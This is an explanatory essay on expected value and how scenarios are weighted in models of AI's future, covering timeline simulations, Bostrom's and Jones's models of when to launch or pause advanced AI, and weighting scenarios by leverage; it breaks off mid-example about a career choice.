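# Expected value and the weighting of scenarios in models of AI's future

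## From a picture of the future to a choice of action

Expected value is the average value of an action's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence use it to decide what to do before they know how fast the technology will develop. A government choosing when to regulate faces this problem, as does a foundation choosing which research to fund. Forecasts vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the American policy institute RAND, reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Early in 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected human-level systems within one to four years.

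The method has six steps. A modeller names the outcome that matters, chooses a type of equation that links causes to that outcome (the functional form), puts probability distributions on the numbers the equation needs (the parameters), and runs the equation many times to see the spread of results. These first four steps produce a forecast. To reach a decision, someone must also attach a value to each outcome and then compare the available actions.

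### Building the forecast

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a convenient case because the model has only eight parameters. Thomas Kwa built it for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its output is a predicted date when AI will be able to carry out 99% of the tasks in AI research and development.

For the functional form Kwa uses two equations that feed each other. One gives the growth rate of software efficiency S, which is how much more a developer gets out of the same computing power:

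S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the ones that remain, so each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. That is twice as much when AI does half the work and a hundred times as much when it does 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly labour and computing power count, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. In the other equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as C × S grows, so better software automates more research, which in turn improves the software.

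Kwa describes the parameters as "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that raising that share from 50% to 73% would take between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold gain in efficiency. Each assumption has a triangular distribution, which peaks at one value and falls in a straight line to zero at either end of the range.

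In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for every parameter, runs the equations forward, records the date on which f passes 99%, and repeats the process with fresh draws. Kwa plotted 40 such runs. Most reach 99% by the early to mid-2030s, and the median date is in 2032. Kwa also ran a sensitivity analysis, fixing one parameter at a time while the others varied. The date depended most on β and on how much progress each step of automation requires. Kwa, who built the model and wrote it up in about 15 hours, puts little weight on the exact year.

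### Why the average input does not give the average outcome

Running the equations once with the average value of each parameter would be quicker, but it can give the wrong answer, as a smaller example shows. Suppose an AI capability doubles at a steady pace, and its doubling time is equally likely to be 4 months or 12 months. A planner wants to know how much the capability will have grown after 24 months.

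| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 12 months | 2 | 4-fold |
| Average of these two results | | 34-fold |
| 8 months, the average doubling time | 3 | 8-fold |

A planner who averages the results gets 34-fold growth, while one who averages the inputs gets 8-fold, less than a quarter as much. The estimates differ because the relationship between doubling time and growth is curved. Shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4 raises growth from 8-fold to 64-fold, but lengthening it from 8 months to 12 lowers growth only to 4-fold. The two 4-month errors are equally likely, but their effects on growth are far from cancelling out.

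Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (Savage, 2026) blames it for projects that run late and over budget, because managers plan with average inputs. According to *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2009), plugging in averages sometimes overstates the average outcome and sometimes understates it. Where the relation is a straight line, there is no error. If the planner asks instead how long the capability will take to grow 64-fold, which is six doublings, the answer is 24 months or 72 months. The average of these is 48 months, which is also the result of using the average doubling time of 8 months. So the same uncertainty can leave the average arrival date unchanged and still quadruple the average growth by a fixed date.

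The capability grows either 64-fold or 4-fold, so the 34-fold average is not a prediction of its growth. The average is useful for comparing actions, but a planner who wants to know what to expect should look at the two results separately.

Forecasters have to use an input of this kind. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised their estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles. Their median had been 5.5 months; Daniel Kokotajlo moved to 4 months and Eli Lifland to 4.5. If the pace held for two years, a doubling time of 5.5 months would mean growth of about 21-fold, while 4 months would mean 64-fold, about three times as much.

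### Attaching values and comparing actions

A spread of dates or growth factors does not yet favour any action. Decision theorists have a standard way to bring in values, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the person can choose. A state is something outside the person's control, such as the weather. An act and a state together produce an outcome. With "action" for act and "scenario" for state, the formula is:

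EV(a) = Σ P(s) × V(a, s), summed over all scenarios s

Here a is one action, s is one scenario, and P(s) is the probability that s comes about. V(a, s) is the value of the outcome if the person takes action a and s comes about. The sign Σ means to multiply P(s) by V(a, s) for every scenario and add up the results. Philosophers usually call this value "utility", meaning how strongly the person prefers the outcome, which need not be an amount of money. The person works out the sum for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

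Suppose the capability in the doubling-time example is skill at breaking into computer systems, and a company must choose a defence today that will still work in two years. A light defence copes with 10-fold growth. A heavy one copes with 100-fold growth but costs more. Say the light defence is worth 10 if it holds and 0 if it fails, and the heavy one is worth 6 either way, after its cost. Then:

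- EV(light) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5
- EV(heavy) = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6

The company should build the heavy defence. If its planners had used the average doubling time, they would have expected 8-fold growth, assumed the light defence would hold, and chosen it for its payoff of 10 over the heavy defence's 6.

The best choice depends on the size of the values as well as their ranking. If a failed light defence is worth 3 instead of 0, it is still the worst outcome, but the light defence now averages 6.5 and becomes the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%, where two sets of values that rank the outcomes in the same order lead to opposite advice. Simulations of AI progress don't supply these values. Someone has to judge how much worse a catastrophe would be than a delay,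 and Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may judge this differently.

The formula also requires that exactly one of the scenarios come about, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because P(s) does not depend on a, the action must not change the probabilities either. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, but a treaty to slow AI is meant to change how fast AI develops. A planner weighing such a treaty can define the scenarios by facts that the treaty does not affect, such as how hard further progress turns out to be, or can replace P(s) with the probability of s given a.

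### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

The doubling-time example averages over different doubling times, but it assumes that each one stays constant for two years. Not knowing whether the doubling time is 4 months or 12 is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right numbers to put into a given equation. Whether the doubling time stays constant is a matter of structural uncertainty, because it affects which equation, or which causes, belong in the model.

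*Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) gives an example. DICE, a model economists use to estimate the harm from carbon emissions, needs a value for how much extra heat a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. Nobody knows the exact value, so economists try a range. But DICE had no term for frozen ground that thaws as the planet warms and releases methane, which causes more warming. Trying more values for the trapped heat does not add this feedback to the model.

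Monte Carlo simulation varies a model's parameters but not its equations, so its results can look much more certain than they should. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) examined a model that compared two operations for a dangerous swelling of the aorta. The model already drew its parameters from distributions, and it put the chance that the newer operation was worth its cost at 1.1%, with a limit of £20,000 per year of healthy life gained. Three of its assumptions about death rates were open to doubt. Removing any one of them raised the chance, to 8.1% at most. Removing all three gave a different but defensible model in which the chance was 52%, so a health service would have been wrong to treat the original result as settling the question.

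Jackson and colleagues recommend averaging over several models, with more weight on those that the data support. That works where there are data on how patients fared. AI forecasters have much less data, and they disagree widely about model structure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that people disagree strongly about whether growth in the time horizon is superexponential (each doubling takes less time than the one before), and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". In the same group's *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the median date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than in its previous model, and improvements to the modelling accounted for more of the change than new evidence did.

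Even after a forecast misses, it can be hard to tell which kind of error caused the miss. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's estimates that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. They looked for errors in both the parameters and the structure but reached no strong conclusion.

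### Stories and branches

*The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020), a review of modelling practice, warns that good outcomes in a model do not ensure good outcomes in the world. According to the review, modellers mostly ignore the full range of uncertainties and do some form of scenario analysis instead. But "scenario" has two meanings, and only one fits the formula.

A scenario can be a story. AI 2027 is a narrative of rapid automation, set near the year its authors thought most likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland argues that the story's detail is worth having even where a particular detail is unlikely. A story need not be a forecast. The group's later *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence until that year, is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The Centre for Future Generations chose the five stories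 in *The future of AI*, which range from a collapse of progress to an intelligence explosion, for variety as well as plausibility so that officials could test policies against them. All of these stories can be useful without a probability. Each added detail can only make a story less likely, and a story with hundreds of details has almost no chance of coming true as written.

A scenario can also be one branch in a set that covers every possibility without overlap. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The other branch, in which it arrives later or never, has the remaining probability. These branches contain little detail, but they can go into the formula unchanged. The runs of a Monte Carlo simulation can also be used this way. Each of Kwa's 40 trajectories is a branch with a weight of 1/40. If a planner gave each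 of the Centre's five stories a probability of 20%, the probabilities would add up to 100%, but the actual future might match none of the stories.

### Four ways to use the answer

Planners who accept every step so far still disagree about how to act on the result. Some would take the action with the highest expected value, because an explicit model at least lets others check its assumptions. Others would give more weight to scenarios in which they have more leverage, meaning the same effort would improve the outcome more. More cautious planners would correct the model's answer before acting on it, as Lifland did when he moved the AI Futures Project model's median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Sarma and colleagues want governments to look for plans that work across many scenarios instead of treating forecasts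 as "point estimates to optimize around".

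## The case for an explicit model and the action with the highest expected value

Anyone who decides when to release a dangerous technology trades some deaths against others, whether or not they calculate the tradeoff. People who favour explicit models want planners to do this calculation openly so that others can correct their mistakes. They also value the unexpected results that models can produce. Once the model is as good as the planner can make it, they would take the action with the highest expected value, because every other action does worse on average by the planner's own estimates.

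In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this approach to the question of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation. He prefers this to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette, which, he points out, treats not playing as safe, although about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Either analogy can mislead if its numbers are left unstated, so he uses explicit ones.

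### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. The average living person has about 40 years left. He supposes that a superintelligence that turned out well would produce medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

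(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The general form of the rule is:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 is the rate after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so 40 years gives an m0 of 0.025 and 1,400 years gives an m1 of about 0.0007.

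The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. It would fall from 97% to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. Someone who doubts the medical assumption can therefore change that figure and see the effect. The rule counts only people who are already alive, a restriction that philosophers call a person-affecting view.

### Choosing a date

Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people go on dying in the meantime. To weigh one against the other, Bostrom assumes that the risk of a fatal launch starts at p0 and shrinks at a steady rate k, so that after t years it is p0 × e^(−kt). A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are then:

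E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−kt)) / m1

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the many years of life that follow.

The best date is the one at which a little more waiting neither helps nor hurts. Write p for the risk at that moment. Per year of waiting, the fall in risk adds k × p / m1 years of life expectancy, and the person also lives through the year itself. Against this, the person may die before the launch and miss the long life, which costs m0 × (1 − p) / m1. Setting the gains equal to the loss gives:

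k × p / m1 + 1 = m0 × (1 − p) / m1

Solving for p gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k). Suppose the risk starts at 50%:

| Rate k at which risk shrinks | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (1% a year) | 69% | none |
| 0.1 (about 10% a year) | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 1 (63% a year) | 2.4% | 3.0 years |

The best wait is longest when safety research advances at a moderate rate. When research is slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, and when it is fast, the work is soon done. Few people would guess that pessimism about safety research can be a reason to launch sooner, and supporters of explicit models have results like this in mind when they argue for using them.

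The advice to wait need not postpone the launch forever. The average living person will still have about 40 years left next year, but the risk will have fallen and the threshold will not have moved, so a planner who puts off the launch by three years today will have a shorter wait left in a year's time. Bostrom does see a danger of endless delay if people discount the near future so steeply that they keep putting off the launch, or if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

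### Choosing a date without knowing the rate

Nobody knows k, so suppose the three rates in the table are equally likely and the planner must fix one date in advance. The wait t that maximizes the average of E(t) over the three rates is about 3.7 years. A planner who used the average rate, 0.37, would wait 5.7 years. As before, using the average input gives a different result from averaging the outcomes, and here the difference changes the choice of action. Averaging the best waits for the three rates doesn't give the best single wait either, since it gives 4.2 years.

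| Plan | Average life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Launch at once | 700 years |
| Wait 5.7 years (best for the average rate) | 913 years |
| Wait 3.7 years (best single date) | 923 years |
| Learn the rate first, then choose | 956 years |

A planner who uses the average rate loses about nine years of life expectancy, or 1%, compared with one who averages correctly. A planner who launches at once loses over 220 years. The exact date therefore matters much less than waiting some years, but a planner could not have known this without doing the calculation. Finding out the true rate before choosing would add another 33 years, more than three times the gain from averaging correctly.

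### What the years are worth

The calculation so far counts every year of life equally. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates the best wait under other value functions. In the results below, the risk again starts at 50%, and the pace of safety research is the percentage by which the risk falls each year.

| How the planner values years | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
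|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less the more one has | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Every row of the first column assumes the same facts about AI, but the recommendation changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years and back again because the threshold changes. A discount rate ρ lowers it to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + k), because distant centuries then count for little and there is less to gain from hurrying. With the risk falling by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold from 69% to 37%. The starting risk of 50% lies between the two, so a planner who would have launched at once has to wait. When safety research is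 fast, k is much larger than ρ, and the discount rate has little effect on the threshold.

A higher discount rate can either lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year and life after the launch is no better than life today, only longer, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 6.7. An impatient person cares less about living for centuries but more about starting the better life soon. Whether a government's impatience favours an early launch therefore depends on how good it expects life to become and on how fast the risk falls.

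The best date also differs from person to person. For someone with ten years left to live, the threshold is almost 50% when k is 0.1, so at 50% risk they should want to wait less than a month before launch. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier dates, and that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore lean toward earlier dates too.

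### Whose future counts

Bostrom's list of earlier models includes one that Binder published in 2021. The only goal in this model is for humanity to survive until it has a safe superintelligence. Waiting is risky because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, might wipe out humanity first. If λ is the yearly chance of that and the risk from launching shrinks at a yearly rate k, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to λ / (λ + k).

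This is Bostrom's threshold with m1 set to zero and with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of one person's yearly risk of death. An average person's chance of dying in a year is 2.5% in Bostrom's model, while Binder uses 0.1% as an example for extinction. With k at 0.1, a planner who counts existing people's years should launch when the risk from launching falls to 19%, after 9.5 years. One who wants humanity to survive should wait until it falls to 1%, after 39 years. If k is 0.01, the first planner should launch immediately and the second should wait 170 years.

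Binder concludes from this that sharing a technique that makes AI safer could raise the chance of extinction, if it encourages someone to launch who would otherwise have held back. Suppose the technique cuts the risk of a launch from 25% to 15%. With k at 0.1, a government that cares only about its own citizens' lives would wait at 25% but launch at 15%. Humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

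An objection to the 97% rule also rests on concern for the future. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk of the launch to be read as the share of people it kills, instead of the chance that it kills everyone. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, so it would pass the test too. Most people would call that launch an atrocity. But anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive, while the survivors of a massacre could have descendants.

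Bostrom replies that the rule shows only whether life expectancy rises. It does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it ignores how gains and losses are distributed among people and whether extra years lose their value. He built the later models to include some of what it leaves out. He adds that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to advance is not, even if the two have equal results on some measure.

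The reply is fair about the 97%, but the later timing models also treat a chance of killing everyone like the certain death of the same share of people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, expected life-years are highest with a launch after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies. The fault is in the value function, which a planner can change without giving up expected value. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths can add a further loss for it, which makes the best wait longer.

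### How much extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, and asks when society should stop using it. He made up the 1% for illustration.

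As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another rise in income. Jones measures this by dividing the value of a year of life by a person's yearly consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. The best policy is to keep using the AI until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% / 1% = 10.

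How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard function in which a number γ sets the curvature:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

In this formula, c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich people already are. The ratio then climbs from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the cumulative chance of extinction reaches 33%. When γ is 2, utility can never rise above ū, and the ratio reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. Changing the annual risk can matter just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the target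 ratio is 5, which is below the starting ratio of 6, so the best policy is not to start.

Jones also works out the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking for each of several benefits:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

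With γ at 2, unlimited wealth justifies barely more risk than 10% growth, because people soon have nearly all the utility that consumption can give. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies about six times as much risk as growth alone. Extra years do not lose their value the way extra goods do. Most of the 29% comes from the longer lives. Adding Jones's 1% discount rate to both death rates in Bostrom's now-or-never rule gives a limit of 25% for the longer lives alone.

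Caring more about the future can also favour taking more risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Jones, like Bostrom, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, and notes that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

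### Finding and correcting mistakes

Explicit models contain errors, but their supporters see an advantage in other people being able to find those errors. Errors matter more than usual when the model is used to pick the action with the highest score, because that score is often too high by accident, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

Some errors are slight. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but the formula in its appendix yields 31.4 years. Other errors change the advice. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), which extends Jones's growth model, includes a table of the best times to pause AI. In August 2025 Houlden added a note that the code behind the table had found local optima, not the best answers overall. With the corrected code, some pause was best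 in cases where the table had none.

Jones (2025) has a second model, in a March 2025 draft of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, of how much a country should spend on making AI safer. American government agencies typically value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. The model assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP removes a quarter of it. Jones sets γ to 2 throughout. By his equations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the country also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the best policy is to spend 29.5%.

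These results are inconsistent with the value of life they assume. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is that the equations use ten years to calculate the benefits of the spending but one year to calculate what people give up. When both calculations use ten years, the same inputs give an optimal spending level of zero. Counting one future generation raises it to about 2.7% of GDP. So under Jones's starting assumptions, spending is justified only if future people count.

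Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with ten million runs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. Even with the arithmetic corrected, such an average would not be the best amount to spend. A government must choose one budget before it knows which run is closest to the truth, so it should compare the average payoff of each possible budget, just as the planner with three possible rates had to compare dates.

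### Pausing at the right moment

A steady fall in risk is a simplification, because researchers can probably learn more about a dangerous system once they have it. Bostrom therefore also models two phases, one before the system exists and one after. In one of his examples, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before the system is ready. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five more, after which progress is slower still. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready and then launch. If the planner can also speed up the first phase, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip those five years and still take the pause.

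The length of the best pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends a good deal on where its model sets the breaks between periods. Across the eight versions of the example, the paper lists 44 cases in which some pause is best. In 32 of them, the pause ends exactly when safety research slows down, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The finding that a pause is worth most just after the system is ready follows from assuming that research goes fastest then. That assumption is plausible, but the 1.3-year figure is not independent evidence of how long to wait.

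Bostrom then lets the planner run safety tests during the pause and decide what to do as the results come in. In one version, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner is better off both times. In the second version, a planner without tests has to wait a long time in case the system is very dangerous, which wastes years if it is not. Good test results allow an earlier launch, and the years saved are worth more than the small rise in average risk. A planner who judged the tests only by whether they lowered the risk at launch would reject them in this version.

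None of this shows that a real government or company should pause. A pause might come too early, move the work to less careful developers, or end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities if computing power has kept growing during it. Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". To apply it, a planner also needs to know how much time a given measure would gain.

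### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

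The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run into its forecasting model the next day. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research, which has a much larger effect in the forecasting model. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A company with limited willingness to slow down would want to know that the six-week delay probably slows progress less than the 14-day waits, since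 most people would expect the opposite from the lengths alone.

A planner can use Bostrom's first timing model to judge whether a delay of two or three days is worthwhile. If the risk of a fatal launch is 50% and falls at the rate k = 0.1, each day of delay adds about 53 days to the average living person's life expectancy, so a delay of two or three days adds 107 to 160 days. If k is 0.01, each day of delay instead shortens life expectancy by 9.5 days.

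This still leaves out Amodei's stated reason for waiting, which was to make the next model safer. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to everyone's expected life. If six weeks of work on security and alignment cut it by even a tenth of a point, the gain would be 1.4 years, far more than the two or three days.

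## The case for weighting scenarios by how much one can change them

Bostrom models the choice of a launch date for the whole world. Most people who plan for AI control far less, perhaps a career or a grant budget. The same effort may do a lot of good in one scenario and none in another, so they need to know how much they can change each scenario as well as how probable it is.

The expected value formula shows how to combine the two. To find out what an effort is worth, a planner subtracts the expected value of doing nothing from the expected value of making the effort:

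Gain = Σ P(s) × [V(effort, s) − V(nothing, s)]

The term in brackets is the leverage in scenario s, so each scenario counts in proportion to its probability times its leverage. Anything the effort cannot change cancels out, so a scenario in which everyone dies whatever the planner does adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is. A scenario in which all goes well whatever the planner does also adds nothing.

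Suppose a foundation thinks that advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. One programme would raise the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points if AI arrives early and would do nothing otherwise. Another costs the same and would raise it by half a point, but only if AI arrives late. The expected gain is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points from the first programme and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points from the second, so the foundation should prepare for early arrival even though it is less likely.

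Planners who weight by leverage are therefore still maximizing expected value. But leverage is hard to estimate, and few people have tried. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney points out that forecasters have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones offer more impact. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, and short timelines put that only a few years away.

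### How the chance of success affects leverage

Leverage depends partly on how likely success already is. Let p be the chance of success in a scenario without the extra effort. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. If an effort multiplies the odds by 1 + ε, the new chance of success is (1 + ε)p / (1 + εp), and the gain is:

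ε × p(1 − p) / (1 + εp)

When ε is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the gain is roughly ε × p(1 − p). Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, so people usually say such an effort shifts the log-odds.

| Chance of success without the effort | p(1 − p) | Gain from raising the odds by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.10 points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.89 points |
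| 50% | 0.25 | 2.38 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.83 points |

The same effort raises the chance of success almost three times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 10% or 90%. In *Success without dignity*, the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky places humanity's chance of avoiding an AI takeover in this middle range, where things could go many ways and extra effort helps most.

A 50% chance can mean that the outcome could easily go either way, though, or that the planner doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard. If p is equally likely to be 95% or 5%, the average is 50%, but p(1 − p) is 0.0475 in both cases, less than a fifth of its value of 0.25 at p = 50%. A planner who is unsure of p should average p(1 − p) over the possible values instead of calculating it from the average p.

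The rule also assumes that an effort shifts the odds by the same factor in every scenario and that success is worth the same in each. If either varies between scenarios, the weight on a scenario becomes P(s) × ε(s) × p(1 − p) × v(s), where v(s) is the value of success in scenario s. Most disagreement about where leverage is highest concerns ε, p or v.

### Planning only for the worlds where success is likely

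Some people who expect disaster recommend "playing to your outs". Jeffrey Ladish, who proposed the phrase for AI risk, explains in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that it comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still bring a win and plans for drawing one of them. Delaney lists playing to your outs as a reason to plan for longer timelines, because someone who thinks disaster is likely may expect that AI came late in most of the worlds that survive.

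Taken literally, the advice weights each scenario by P(s) × p, when the rule above calls for P(s) × p(1 − p). Suppose AI has a 60% chance of arriving early, with a 10% chance of success, and a 40% chance of arriving late. The share of effort that should go to late arrival then depends on the chance of success there:

| Chance of success if AI arrives late | Weight on late arrival, using p | Weight on late arrival, using p(1 − p) |
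|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 77% | 65% |
| 90% | 86% | 40% |

In the last row, playing to the outs puts 86% of the weight on late arrival, where success is nearly assured. An effort achieves no more there than if AI arrives early, so late arrival should get only 40% of the weight, which is its probability.

The advice does much better when success is unlikely in every scenario, because 1 − p is then close to 1 and p(1 − p) is close to p. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, imagined a 1% chance of success without "warning shots", meaning smaller AI accidents that alert people to the danger, and a 10% chance with them. Weighting by p makes the scenario with warning shots 10 times as important as the one without them, and weighting by p(1 − p) makes it 9.1 times as important.

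Delaney's list also contains the opposite advice, called "firefighting". Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should look at the worlds where it happens, which may have unusually short timelines. This amounts to weighting by 1 − p, a good approximation when p is close to 1 in every scenario.

Ladish has a better argument for playing to the outs than the card-game analogy. Any workable plan probably needs several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. Suppose success requires three independent things, each with a 30% chance, for an overall chance of 2.7%. Raising one of them to 40% raises the overall chance to 3.6%. The whole gain comes in the 9% of worlds where the other two go right, so a researcher should design the work for those worlds. When comparing the project with other uses of the same time, however, the researcher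 must still multiply its benefits by 9%. People who forget to do this can talk themselves into almost any project. A plan that relies on five such assumptions, each with a 30% chance, works in only 0.24% of worlds. For this reason, Ladish warns against assuming "comfortable improbabilities".

Ladish was replying to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had urged people to maximize the log-odds of humanity's survival. Log-odds are convenient for describing an effort's effect but are a poor measure of its value. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 1.1% shifts the log-odds as much as raising it from 50% to 52.4%, but the second improvement prevents 24 times as much expected loss.

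### Whether to take a master's degree

Trevor Levin applies the idea of leverage to a career choice in *Timelines to what?* (2026), an essay in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In his example, someone who wants to work on AI policy can take a job in January 2027 or study for a master's degree until the end of 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful, but only until the end of 2036.

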